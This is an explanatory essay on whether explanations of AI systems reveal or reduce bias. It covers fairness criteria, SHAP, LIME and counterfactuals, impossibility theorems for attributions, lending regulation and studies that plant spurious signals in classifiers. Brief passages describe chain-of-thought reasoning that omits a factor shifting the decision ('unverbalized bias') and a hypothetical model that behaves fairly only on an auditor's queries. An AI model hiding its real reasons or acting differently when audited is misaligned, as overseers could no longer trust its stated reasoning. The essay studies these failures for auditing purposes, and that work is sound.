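# Why explaining an AI system may not reveal or reduce its bias, and how explanations change perceived fairness

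## What fairness and explanation mean, and why explanations were expected to help

Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing people why an AI system makes its decisions. Lenders, employers and courts rely on automated scores, and some have disadvantaged particular groups. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou et al., 2024) cites a reoffending score that rated Black defendants as riskier than they were and a health-care score that disadvantaged Black patients. Many researchers and regulators recommend explanations as a remedy, reasoning that people who can see why a system makes its decisions can tell whether it discriminates.

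Suppose a woman in the United States applies for a loan and the lender's scoring system gives her too few points. The lender sends her a letter with four reasons for the refusal: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on her credit report. These reasons come from a sample letter in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules on consumer credit. She suspects that the lender discriminates against women. What can she learn about that from the list?

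The lender's list of reasons tells a woman who was refused credit very little about whether the lender is biased against women. Her sex is not on the list, but her occupation is, and men and women are spread unevenly across occupations. The list also covers only her application, whereas a difference between groups appears only across many, and she has no figures on the other applicants. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the lender to give the principal reasons, which must be factors it actually scored, but not to describe how or why a factor counted against her. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. She therefore knows that her occupation lowered her score, but not by how much, or how many women the lender refuses for the same reason.

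### Fairness of outcomes

Sex, in this example, is a protected attribute: a characteristic, like race or age, on which the law restricts discrimination or people judge it wrong. Occupation may be a proxy, meaning a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about one that is. Outcome fairness concerns the decisions themselves, and researchers measure it by comparing groups. Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $Y$ for what really happens (1 if the person would repay) and $\hat{Y}$ for the decision (1 if the lender approves). Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

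$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) presents this as a stricter version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. A lender that approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women fails both tests, because the women's approval rate is only 75% of the men's.

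An error-rate disparity is a difference between groups in how often the system makes a given kind of mistake. For wrongful refusals it is

$$P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

and there is a matching quantity for wrongful approvals. When both are zero, the system satisfies equalized odds, a criterion that Hardt and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender can rarely compute these figures in full, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

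Parity and equalized odds can conflict. Suppose that 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, and its approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points. If it had to approve 50 from each group, it would do best to approve all 50 creditworthy women and 50 of the 70 creditworthy men, wrongly refusing 29% of creditworthy men and no creditworthy women. Hardt and colleagues favour equalized odds partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Someone who prefers parity can reply that the repayment figures may reflect past discrimination, in which case predicting them accurately does little to justify unequal approval rates.

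*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts two independent proofs that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a system cannot satisfy both equalized odds and calibration except in highly restrictive cases. Calibration here means that people with the same score repay equally often, whichever group they belong to. Calling a system's outcomes fair therefore requires choosing a criterion, and an explanation of the system does not determine which one to use.

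### Individuals, unawareness and perception

Group rates can look acceptable even when two nearly identical applicants receive opposite decisions. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment. It is usually written as $D(M(x), M(y)) \leq d(x, y)$, which means that the difference $D$ between system $M$'s decisions about persons $x$ and $y$ may not exceed the difference $d$ between those persons. The requirement is hard to apply because somebody has to define $d$ by deciding which applicants are alike for the purpose of a loan, such as whether a nurse and an electrician with the same income count as similar.

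Fairness through unawareness is the view that a system is fair if it does not use protected attributes. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, calls this the "folk theory" of fairness and says the check is easy to do but hard to defend. Anyone can see from a list of inputs that race is missing. But if a lending model uses a postal code that correlates with both race and repayment, its predictions will still differ by race. Unawareness can also do harm by ruling out a useful correction. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024), a review of 175 articles, gives the example of standardised tests. Richer students can pay for coaching and resits, so the same mark may predict different college results in different groups. A model that cannot take group into account will then misjudge some students.

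US lending rules are now close to unawareness. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* forbids lenders to consider race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. A neutral criterion such as occupation breaches the rule only if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage a group. Until recently the regulation also contained an "effects test", which covered practices with unequal results regardless of intent. The agency removed it in a rule of April 22, 2026, according to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a post on the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, defended the change as a return to the text of the statute. Two civic organisations sued in October to stop it. Writing for their lawyers, Rouzer (2026) described the old test in *Trump Administration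 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* as a longstanding ban on practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. If the rule survives, unequal approval rates will not be enough to prove a breach of the statute, and evidence about a lender's reasons, including the explanations it gives, will matter more.

Perceived fairness, by contrast, is how fair people say a decision, a procedure or the information about it is, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Following a scheme from organisational psychology, Deck and colleagues divide it into a distributive part (was the refusal itself fair?), a procedural part (was it fair to score her occupation?) and an informational part (did the letter tell her enough?). One person can judge the three parts differently. The applicant might find the letter clear and courteous and, for that reason, be angrier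 about how the lender reached its decision.

### How explanations work

Most of the methods below are post-hoc, meaning they are separate techniques for explaining a model that has already been trained. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model does.

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. SHAP, one of the two best-known methods, takes its rule from the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the average applicant scores 60 and our applicant scores 40, and that only two features matter. If one knows only her occupation, the expected score is 50; if one knows only her recent inquiries, it is 55. Occupation then takes off 10 points when it comes first and 15 when it comes second, for an average of 12.5. Inquiries take off 5 or 10, for an average of 7.5. The two shares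 add up to the whole shortfall of 20. With $n$ features the rule averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. For a scorecard that adds up points, order makes no difference, and a feature's share is the applicant's points on it minus the average applicant's. The CFPB commentary accepts this calculation as one way to choose the reasons in a refusal letter, so the letter is a crude attribution without the numbers.

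LIME, the other well-known attribution method, builds a local approximation of the model around one application. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Even if the model is complicated overall, the sum may describe it well enough for applications close to this one. The quality of the approximation depends on which copies the program makes, and some may describe people who are very unlikely to exist.

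A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change: with two fewer inquiries, say, and one more bank reference, the lender would have approved the loan. Fragkathoulas and colleagues write the search as finding the nearest alternative $x'$ that the model $f$ decides differently:

$$x' = \arg\min \; \text{distance}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

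Counterfactual explanations are the kind an applicant can most readily act on, provided she is able to make the changes they describe. Counterfactual fairness, a separate concept, means that the decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Testing for it requires a causal model of what else in her life would then have been different.

Some models, such as a points table, a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree, need no separate explainer because a person can read them. The model is its own explanation, so fidelity is not in question, although Fragkathoulas and colleagues note that such models may lose accuracy on complicated data. But a person can read a model without knowing its effects. For example, a reviewer may see that certain occupations lose 15 points without knowing how many of the people in them are women.

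Language models have added another kind of explanation, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the written reasoning can influence the decision. That gives it a better claim to be an explanation than a justification written afterwards. But the original application also remains in the input, so the applicant's name and address can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Researchers use the term "unverbalized bias" for a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but is missing from its stated reasons.

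### Three hopes

People who recommend explanation methods expect them to help people detect and correct bias in an AI system, and to help those affected make sound judgments about its fairness. There is a reasonable argument for each expectation.

Explanations were expected, first, to help detect bias. Comparing approval rates can reveal a gap but not how it arose, and it can miss unequal treatment altogether. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel and approval rates are equal. To catch such cases, Ferrara trains a second model to predict each person's protected attribute from the Shapley values alone. If it does better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently. Counterfactuals offer another test, because they show how much refused applicants would have to change to be approved. If women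 would have to change more than men on average, that is a disparity that approval rates do not measure. A single applicant, unlike a regulator, usually has no group figures to look at, so an explanation may be the only evidence she gets.

This led to the hope that explanations would help people correct bias. An engineer who knows which feature causes a gap can remove it or retrain the model with a penalty on that feature's influence, and Deck and colleagues list published methods of both types. A loan officer can override the system, that is, decide against its recommendation. An override is corrective if the recommendation was wrong and detrimental if it was right. An explanation ought to help the officer judge whether to override, because a recommendation to refuse a loan deserves more deference if it rests on an unpaid debt than if it rests on a postal code.

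*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) starts from the point that opaque systems are prone to unfair results because their soundness is hard to assess. A person affected by a decision who knows the grounds for it can check them against the facts and her own sense of what should count, and she can appeal. Many advocates also expect explanations to raise trust. That aim may conflict with helping people check decisions, since an honest account of a bad system should lower trust. Deck and colleagues argue instead for appropriate perceptions, meaning that people view a system positively if and only if it is fair.

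### When outcomes and perceptions disagree

That standard needs two measurements, one of outcomes and one of opinion, and they combine in four ways.

| | People think it fair | People think it unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes are fair** | Justified confidence | Mistaken distrust |
| **Outcomes are unfair** | False reassurance | Justified distrust |

Suppose a lender starts explaining its decisions, and its customers then rate it as less fair. If the lender has been refusing creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, the explanations have helped by replacing false reassurance with justified distrust. If its error rates are equal and customers were only alarmed by an unfamiliar factor, the lower ratings are a mistake. A rise in the ratings could also be justified or mistaken, and in either case questionnaires alone cannot show which.

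The table is a simplification because it compares opinions only with outcomes, and people also care about procedure. An applicant may believe that a lender should not count anyone's occupation against them, even if its approval and error rates are the same for every group. Equal rates do not show that she is wrong, because she objects to how the lender makes its decisions.

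## What can be proved about explanations and unfairness

Checking how much credit a feature attribution gives to the protected attribute is the most direct way to look for discrimination in it, but the result doesn't establish whether the model is fair. A small example shows that a model can be biased when this number is low and fair when it is high.

### The career-gap example

Suppose a company uses a model to decide which job applicants to interview. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 20 people in A and 60 in B have a recorded career gap. The model receives each applicant's group and whether they have a gap, and approves exactly the applicants without one. It therefore approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, or 60% of all applicants. The model does not use group in its decisions, but it fails demographic parity by 40 percentage points.

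Now take a member of B whom the model refused. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, her result is 0 and the average is 0.6, so the Shapley values have to divide a shortfall of 0.6 between group and gap. They depend on the expected prediction when one knows only some of the features, and there are two common ways to fill in the rest. One is to draw the missing feature independently, from all 200 applicants. The other is to draw it conditionally, from the applicants who share the features one already knows. The expected predictions differ in a single entry:

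| What one knows about her | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| She belongs to B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| She has a career gap | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over the two possible orders gives, with independent draws,

$$\phi_{\text{group}} = \tfrac12(0.6-0.6)+\tfrac12(0-0)=0, \qquad \phi_{\text{gap}} = \tfrac12(0-0.6)+\tfrac12(0-0.6)=-0.6$$

and with conditional draws

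$$\phi_{\text{group}} = \tfrac12(0.4-0.6)+\tfrac12(0-0)=-0.1, \qquad \phi_{\text{gap}} = \tfrac12(0-0.6)+\tfrac12(0-0.4)=-0.5$$

Both calculations use the same model, applicant and approval rates. Independent draws remove the link between group and gap, so membership of B cannot make a gap more likely, and the calculation assigns zero to group. Conditional draws keep the link, so the calculation assigns part of the proxy's effect to group.

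Zero is the right answer to whether changing the group entry alone would change the decision, and -0.1 is the right answer to whether membership of B lowers an applicant's expected result. But conditional draws give credit to a feature the model ignores, so the -0.1 alone doesn't show whether the model uses group directly or only a proxy for it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, defines SHAP with conditional draws. A reader of a SHAP report needs to know whether the software used them.

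Real files usually hold many proxies. When the other features together carry the information in the protected attribute, hiding the attribute makes little difference. Researchers call this redundant encoding. A career gap alone is a weak encoding, because guessing "B" for everyone with a gap and "A" for everyone else would be correct for only 140 of the 200 applicants. With a home address, a first name and a college added, the guesses might be nearly perfect.

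Conditional draws also reveal less of the disparity as more features overlap. In the example, every member of B gets -0.1 for group and every member of A gets +0.1, a difference of 0.2, although the approval rates differ by 0.4. Group gets a nonzero share only when it comes first in the order. If nine fields in the file each revealed the career gap (employment dates, pension contributions and so on), group would come first in one order out of ten. Its share for members of B would shrink to -0.02, even though the approval rates would still be 80% and 40%.

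So a low attribution is not sufficient for group fairness, and it is not necessary either. Suppose the company changes the model to approve everyone without a gap, plus 40 of the 60 members of B with a gap, chosen by lot. Both groups now have an approval rate of 80%. A member of B with a gap has a two-thirds chance of approval, and her attribution to group is +0.2 with independent draws and about +0.08 with conditional draws. For a member of A with a gap, independent draws give about -0.27. The model achieves exact demographic parity by using group. The member of A may still object to unequal treatment, which is a different standard from parity.

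Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, make both points in general terms. A zero for the sensitive attribute may only mean that the explanation gives the weight to a correlated feature instead. And since many methods for making models fairer deliberately use the attribute, including the one Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalized odds, a zero "might even be alarming rather than reassuring". When an explanation takes the form of a simplified model, they suggest instead computing the same fairness measure on the simplified model and the original, and checking whether the results agree.

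### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a broader result about a common use of attributions, which is to predict how a person's score would change if one feature were somewhat higher or lower. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help her, and an auditor may want to know whether the score responds to age.

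The theorem rests on two assumptions about the attribution method and one about the models. Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference between this person's prediction and the average prediction over a comparison population, the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Linearity applies when a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature. It requires each feature's share to be what that feature would have received if its contribution had been the whole model. SHAP with independent draws has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another widely used method. SHAP with conditional draws can violate linearity. In the career-gap example, the group feature contributes nothing to the model's output but still receives -0.1.

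The remaining assumption is that, for any behaviour near the applicant's own value, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The baseline must also include people outside the range in question, and the feature must vary continuously or at least take more than a few values, as age, income and the length of a career gap do. A yes-or-no entry does not, so the theorem does not cover an attribution to sex if the file records it as one of two values.

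The proof relies on the fact that an attribution depends on how the model scores people far from the applicant. Suppose a score depends on income alone. The applicant earns $30,000 and scores 40, and the average score is 60. By completeness, income gets an attribution of -20. In one model, the score climbs as income rises from $30,000. In another, it falls at first and recovers at higher incomes. If both curves pass through 40 at $30,000 and average 60 over the baseline, both models give income the same -20, although a small raise would help the applicant under the first and hurt her under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist in a rich class of models, because the class contains a model for every combination of attribution and behaviour near the applicant. Linearity extends the argument to files with many features.

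Now let somebody adopt any rule for converting the attribution into a verdict, "rises" or "falls". The two models have the same attribution, so the rule must return "falls" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is right about the falling model with probability $p$ and about the rising model with probability $1-p$, and these sum to 1. A person who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would do equally well. In the language of hypothesis tests, where sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct verdicts in the two cases, the theorem is

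$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Both rates are worst cases over all models in the class, so the theorem rules out a guarantee of doing better than random guessing, but it does not imply that half of all attributions mislead. A user who knows more about the model can avoid this limit, most obviously when the model is linear. For example, the common methods all correctly recover the direction of an effect on a scorecard that adds up points in proportion to each feature.

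Bilodeau and colleagues also offer a way out, which is to ask the model directly. To learn whether a score responds to a feature, one can change the feature, run the model again and look. They prove that this works if there is a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. Suppose the model either ignores the feature or changes its output by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$. After $n$ random queries the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

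$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, a 1% change in output and a 5% change in the feature, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features varied together, and with ten features it takes roughly 20,000 queries to pass a 90% detection rate.

In the career-gap example, direct queries answer the two questions that the attributions did not separate. Switching the group entry for each of the 200 applicants and running the model again changes no decisions, and counting the decisions gives approval rates of 80% and 40% for the two groups. But someone has to choose the question first and be able to run the model. An applicant can rarely run it, and a regulator may not be able to either.

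### What simple models give up

One response to unreliable explainers is to use only models that people can read. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that, under certain conditions, simplifying a model makes it less accurate and worse for disadvantaged groups.

They assume that each applicant has a true value to the institution, which depends on the applicant's features and not on group. Two people with the same features are equally good candidates. One group is nevertheless at a disadvantage, because fewer of its members have had the chance to acquire the best features. Write $\mu(x,A)$ and $\mu(x,D)$ for the shares of the population with features $x$ in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and $f(x)$ for the value. The disadvantage condition is that whenever $f(x) > f(x')$,

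$$\frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,D)} > \frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',D)}$$

In words, the better the profile, the more the advantaged group outnumbers the disadvantaged group among people who have it. Simplifying means fixing some features, ignoring the rest, and giving everyone who matches on the fixed features the same average score. Dropping variables from a model and using a short decision tree both simplify in this way. The institution then admits people from the highest score down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure efficiency by the average value of those admitted, and equity by the share of them from the disadvantaged group.

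Their example is a college that stops reading admission essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 applicants from each group all have the same grades, but 60 from the advantaged group and 20 from the disadvantaged group wrote strong essays. Only those who wrote strong essays will do well. Without the essays, the college can't tell the 200 applicants apart. If it admits 100 at random, it can expect 40 of them to do well and 50 to come from the disadvantaged group.

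The first theorem is that for every simple rule, some other rule is at least as good on both measures at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. For example, the college could first admit the 20 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays and then fill the other 80 places at random. It would expect to admit about 47 good students and 56 disadvantaged applicants.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that every simplification that ignores group and averages together people of different value creates an incentive to favor the advantaged group. A college that reads the essays gains nothing by considering an applicant's group, since a strong essay is worth the same from anybody. Once it stops reading them, group becomes informative, because 60% of advantaged applicants are good students, against 20% of the others. A college that cared only about quality would now fill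 all 100 places from the advantaged group and get 60 good students instead of 40. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, who found that racial disparities in employers' callbacks grew after some places barred employers from asking about criminal records.

The temptation to use group membership can be strong enough that a decision-maker uses it instead of the real criteria. Suppose good candidates are those who meet at least two of three criteria, and that each advantaged applicant meets each criterion with probability 90% and each disadvantaged applicant with probability 10%. An employer wants to hire half the applicants but can look at only one fact about each. If that fact is one of the criteria, 91% of those hired will be good candidates, compared with 97% if it is group membership.

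Accurate, complicated models are not necessarily fairer than simple ones. In the essay example, a college with 80 places would admit 60 advantaged and 20 disadvantaged applicants if it ranked everybody by essay, the most accurate rule, but about 40 of each if it used a simple random draw. A rule that improves on the random draw in both accuracy and fairness uses the essays and also gives the disadvantaged group priority, so it has to use group membership, which the law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that in many settings group membership stands for something institutions may take into account, such as a poor region or school, and that lawmakers should know what is lost under a ban.

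The disadvantage condition also requires more than a lower average in one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a counterexample in which the averages are 0.182 and 0.174. The disadvantaged group does better both among applicants who have a certain feature and among those who lack it, and is behind overall only because fewer of its members have that feature. A simple rule based on that feature and group then cannot be improved on both counts. They also leave linear models as an open question, so the theorems do not cover the points-based scorecards common in lending.

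### When a targeted explanation helps a regulator

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask what a regulator should do if it cannot understand a lender's whole model. In their economic model, the lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator wants both accuracy and a small difference in average scores between groups. The regulator sees only a summary of the lender's model, which is a linear regression of its scores on a few variables. It can insist on a simple model that it understands completely, or permit a complex one and dictate the coefficients in the summary. If it permits a complex model, the lender chooses everything the summary leaves open to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

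Let $f$ be the most accurate score, $f^P$ the score the regulator would ideally like, and $x_S$ the few variables in the summary. A complex model with a controlled summary is better for the regulator than a simple model if and only if

$$\min_\beta \mathbb{E}\big[(f - f^P - x_{S_1}'\beta)^2\big] < \min_\beta \mathbb{E}\big[(f^P - x_{S_2}'\beta)^2\big]$$

The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the summary does not capture. The right side is the accuracy the regulator loses by restricting its ideal score to a few variables. A complex model is therefore better when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the score. A simple model can be better if the regulator objects very strongly to disparities and no small set of variables predicts group membership well.

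The choice of variables matters just as much. Most explanation tools select the variables that account for most of the model's behaviour, but Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does best with those that account for most of the disagreement. When the concern is a difference between groups, these are the ones that best predict group membership, even if they barely help predict repayment. Their example is a screening model that uses college degrees and career gaps. Half the applicants have a degree and fewer have a gap, so, other things being equal, a general-purpose summary reports the weight on the degree. The hiring manager can then weigh gaps as they like, and if gaps are more common among women, the disparity remains. A summary that reports the weight on gaps lets the company correct it.

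They tried this on about 300,000 US credit files, with 518 variables and summaries of five. The lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. No model uses race, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses. Differences between majority and minority applicants are in percentage points:

| Model | Difference in approval rates | Difference in average scores | Prediction error (mean squared) |
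|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no regulation | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, the lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, the regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |

With a targeted summary, the difference in approvals nearly disappears, and the model still predicts better than either simple model. This is good evidence that an explanation can reduce a disparity if someone designs it to. But that result is for one cut-off. The groups' average scores still differ by about four points, slightly more than under the regulator's own simple model, so a lender that used a different cut-off or set interest rates by score might still treat the groups unequally.

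The regulator in this study also knows how applicants' features, group and repayment are related, and can calculate the right coefficients from those relationships. The lender wants only accuracy. A lender that wanted to discriminate could satisfy the summary and still do so through the other 513 variables. A targeted explanation helps most when the regulator knows what it is looking for, has data on group membership, and faces a problem that a few variables can capture.

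### Equal outcomes from unequal reasoning

In the career-gap example, the attribution shows no apparent bias, but the outcomes are unequal. Popoola and Sheppard consider the opposite case, a model that, like the one Ferrara describes, passes tests of outcomes but reasons differently about different groups. In their example, two loan applicants are identical apart from their group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other.

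As an invented example, suppose every applicant starts with 40 points and needs 50 for approval. An applicant from group A gains 30 for income and loses 6 for debt, ending with 64. An applicant from group B with the same income and debt gains 22 and loses 10, ending with 52. If all applicants so far resemble these two, the approval rates are equal. But if both applicants' debts were 50% larger and the penalties grew in proportion, the applicant from A would have 61 points, while the applicant from B would have 47 and be refused. An attribution could reveal this difference in scoring before it led to any unequal decision.

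Popoola and Sheppard turn the idea into a definition. Let $E$ be the explanation a person receives, $A$ the protected attribute, and $R$ the features relevant to the task, which exclude the protected attribute and its proxies. Explanations are fair if, for every kind $K$ of explanation, all groups $a$ and $b$ and all values $r$ of the relevant features,

$$\Pr(E \in K \mid R=r,\ A=a) = \Pr(E \in K \mid R=r,\ A=b)$$

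Conditional invariance requires that, among people who are alike in all relevant features, each kind of explanation be equally common in every group. The condition applies to populations because people with the same relevant features can still differ in other ways and so receive different explanations.

Whether the career-gap model passes depends on whether a gap counts as relevant to the job and whether the draws are independent or conditional. If a gap is relevant, the condition compares refused members of A with refused members of B. With independent draws, both get 0 for group and -0.6 for the gap, so the model passes even though it approves 80% of A and 40% of B. With conditional draws, refused members of A get +0.1 for group and -0.7 for the gap, while refused members of B get -0.1 and -0.5, so the model fails. If a gap instead counts as a proxy, it is no longer a relevant feature,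 and the condition compares all of A with all of B. The model then fails even with independent draws, because 60% of B but only 20% of A have an explanation in which a gap counts against them. Someone therefore has to decide whether a career gap is a legitimate reason before the condition can be applied.

Failing the condition does not prove that a model is unfair, either. A model may need different weights to judge two groups equally well. For example, it may need to weight test marks differently for coached and uncoached students. Explanations can also differ between groups because the explainer is less accurate for one of them, even when the model treats both alike. The condition is also hard to check because nobody can observe the same applicant as a member of both groups. Some researchers match similar people from different groups. Others change only the group recorded in a person's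 file, but this keeps details that might have been different had the person belonged to the other group, such as a career gap.

Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that explanation methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs can never certify that its reasoning is fair. Their proof uses a hypothetical model that behaves fairly on the cases an explainer tries and unfairly on real applicants, so the explanation reflects only the fair behaviour. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to this because both test a model on artificial cases that may look unlike real ones. But the argument works only if the model can distinguish the explainer's cases from real ones. An auditor can prevent this by submitting genuine applications and checking that the lender uses the same model for its customers. The proof therefore shows that some audits can fail, but it doesn't establish the survey's claim that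 such methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying fairness.

### Possible failures and common ones

A proof that a failure is possible does not show how often it happens. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that infinitely many pairs of models have the same attribution yet behave differently near the applicant. But training does not pick models at random from everything a neural network could represent, and the misleading ones might be rare among those it produces. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule they cover can be improved, but not by how much. Their proof moves only a tiny fraction of the applicants with a given profile, so the gain may be negligible.

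Estimating how often attributions mislead requires assumptions about which models occur or a sample of actual models, and Bilodeau and colleagues use both. For a family of simple curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, they prove that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They tested whether attributions could identify which way a feature pushed the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and two methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

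Those results suggest that the failures are common for questions about small changes to a single feature. They do not show how often an auditor would miss discrimination, because none of the tests compared groups. That rate would depend on how strongly the features in a given file encode group membership and on which explanation method the auditor used.

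## Tests of explanation methods on models with known behaviour

An examiner can find out how often explanations miss discrimination by testing them on models whose bias is already known. The examiner either trains a model to be biased or measures the bias of an existing one directly, for example by changing the sex recorded in each file and running the model again. An explanation method passes if its explanations point to the feature responsible, or at least look different from those of an unbiased model. The examiner can then count both misses and false alarms.

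An early study by Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, had encouraging results on COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They had no access to the scoring system, so they trained a copy to reproduce its ratings from defendants' records, including race. In the copy, the Shapley value for race had an average size of 0.05, compared with 0.01 after they shuffled the race entries at random. Being white made a low-risk rating more likely, and being African American made it less likely. But these values describe the copy, which received race as an input whether or not COMPAS uses it. They also proposed treating a value near zero as a sign of demographic parity, but as the career-gap example showed, a model can have a value of zero for group and still fail parity.

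### Biases the examiner does not suspect

Jain and colleagues knew they were looking for race. An auditor who suspects that a hiring model penalises career gaps can likewise check how much weight the explanations give to such gaps. An auditor who has never thought of career gaps, and hopes to discover the problem from the explanations, has a harder task.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that situation with image classifiers, in which it is easy to plant a bias. They planted spurious signals, meaning features that predict the answer in the training data but have no meaningful connection with the task. For example, some of their models estimated age from X-rays of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image from a child who had not reached puberty, so the models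 learned to treat the tag as a sign of youth. Other models learned from images with added stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they took images that it did not assign to the linked class $j$, added the signal, and counted how many switched to $j$:

$$\text{score} = P\bigl(f(x\text{ with signal}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

A model with a score above 0.85 counted as biased, and one with scores below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as clean.

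They then tried three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps are feature attributions for images, and show which pixels mattered. Concept scores measure how much a concept the examiner names, such as "tag", affects the output. The third method ranks the training images by their influence on a given prediction. On images that contained the signal, heatmaps and concept scores could pick up tags and stripes, but did less well with blur. An examiner who doesn't know about the tag may have only ordinary images to look at, and on those no method reliably separated biased models from clean ones. Heatmaps also sometimes gave false alarms, highlighting the signal in models that didn't use it.

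In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The researchers compared three explanation methods with predictions alone, and warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people notice that a model was relying on a spurious signal. With the warning, only concept scores helped, and only when the signal was visible.

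Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain information about unsuspected signals, even if people often cannot see it. They objected to the scores that Adebayo and colleagues had used to compare heatmaps. On images without the signal, the similarity score between biased and clean models was 0.996 for heatmaps of pure noise and 0.991 for ideal heatmaps, which Cardozo and colleagues designed to expose a planted stripe. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that a heatmap is uninformative.

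In their own test, a second model takes the place of the human examiner. For each of three planted signals they trained 100 biased and 100 clean models on pictures of simple shapes. A classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each type. It then had to judge from explanations of the remaining 60 whether each model was biased. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the classifier did better:

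| Type of explanation | Square in corner | Stripe | Noise over whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Influential training images | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% |

On the hardest images, which neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class linked with it, the classifier was right 59% to 69% of the time with heatmaps and 71% to 86% with influential training images. So the explanations do contain traces of a bias that an ordinary examiner would not notice. But the classifier could find them only because it had learned from 140 labelled models, half of which had that signal. An auditor has no such collection for a bias that nobody has thought of. The reply also does not undermine the experiment with 200 people, which did not depend on similarity scores.

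### The hate-speech study

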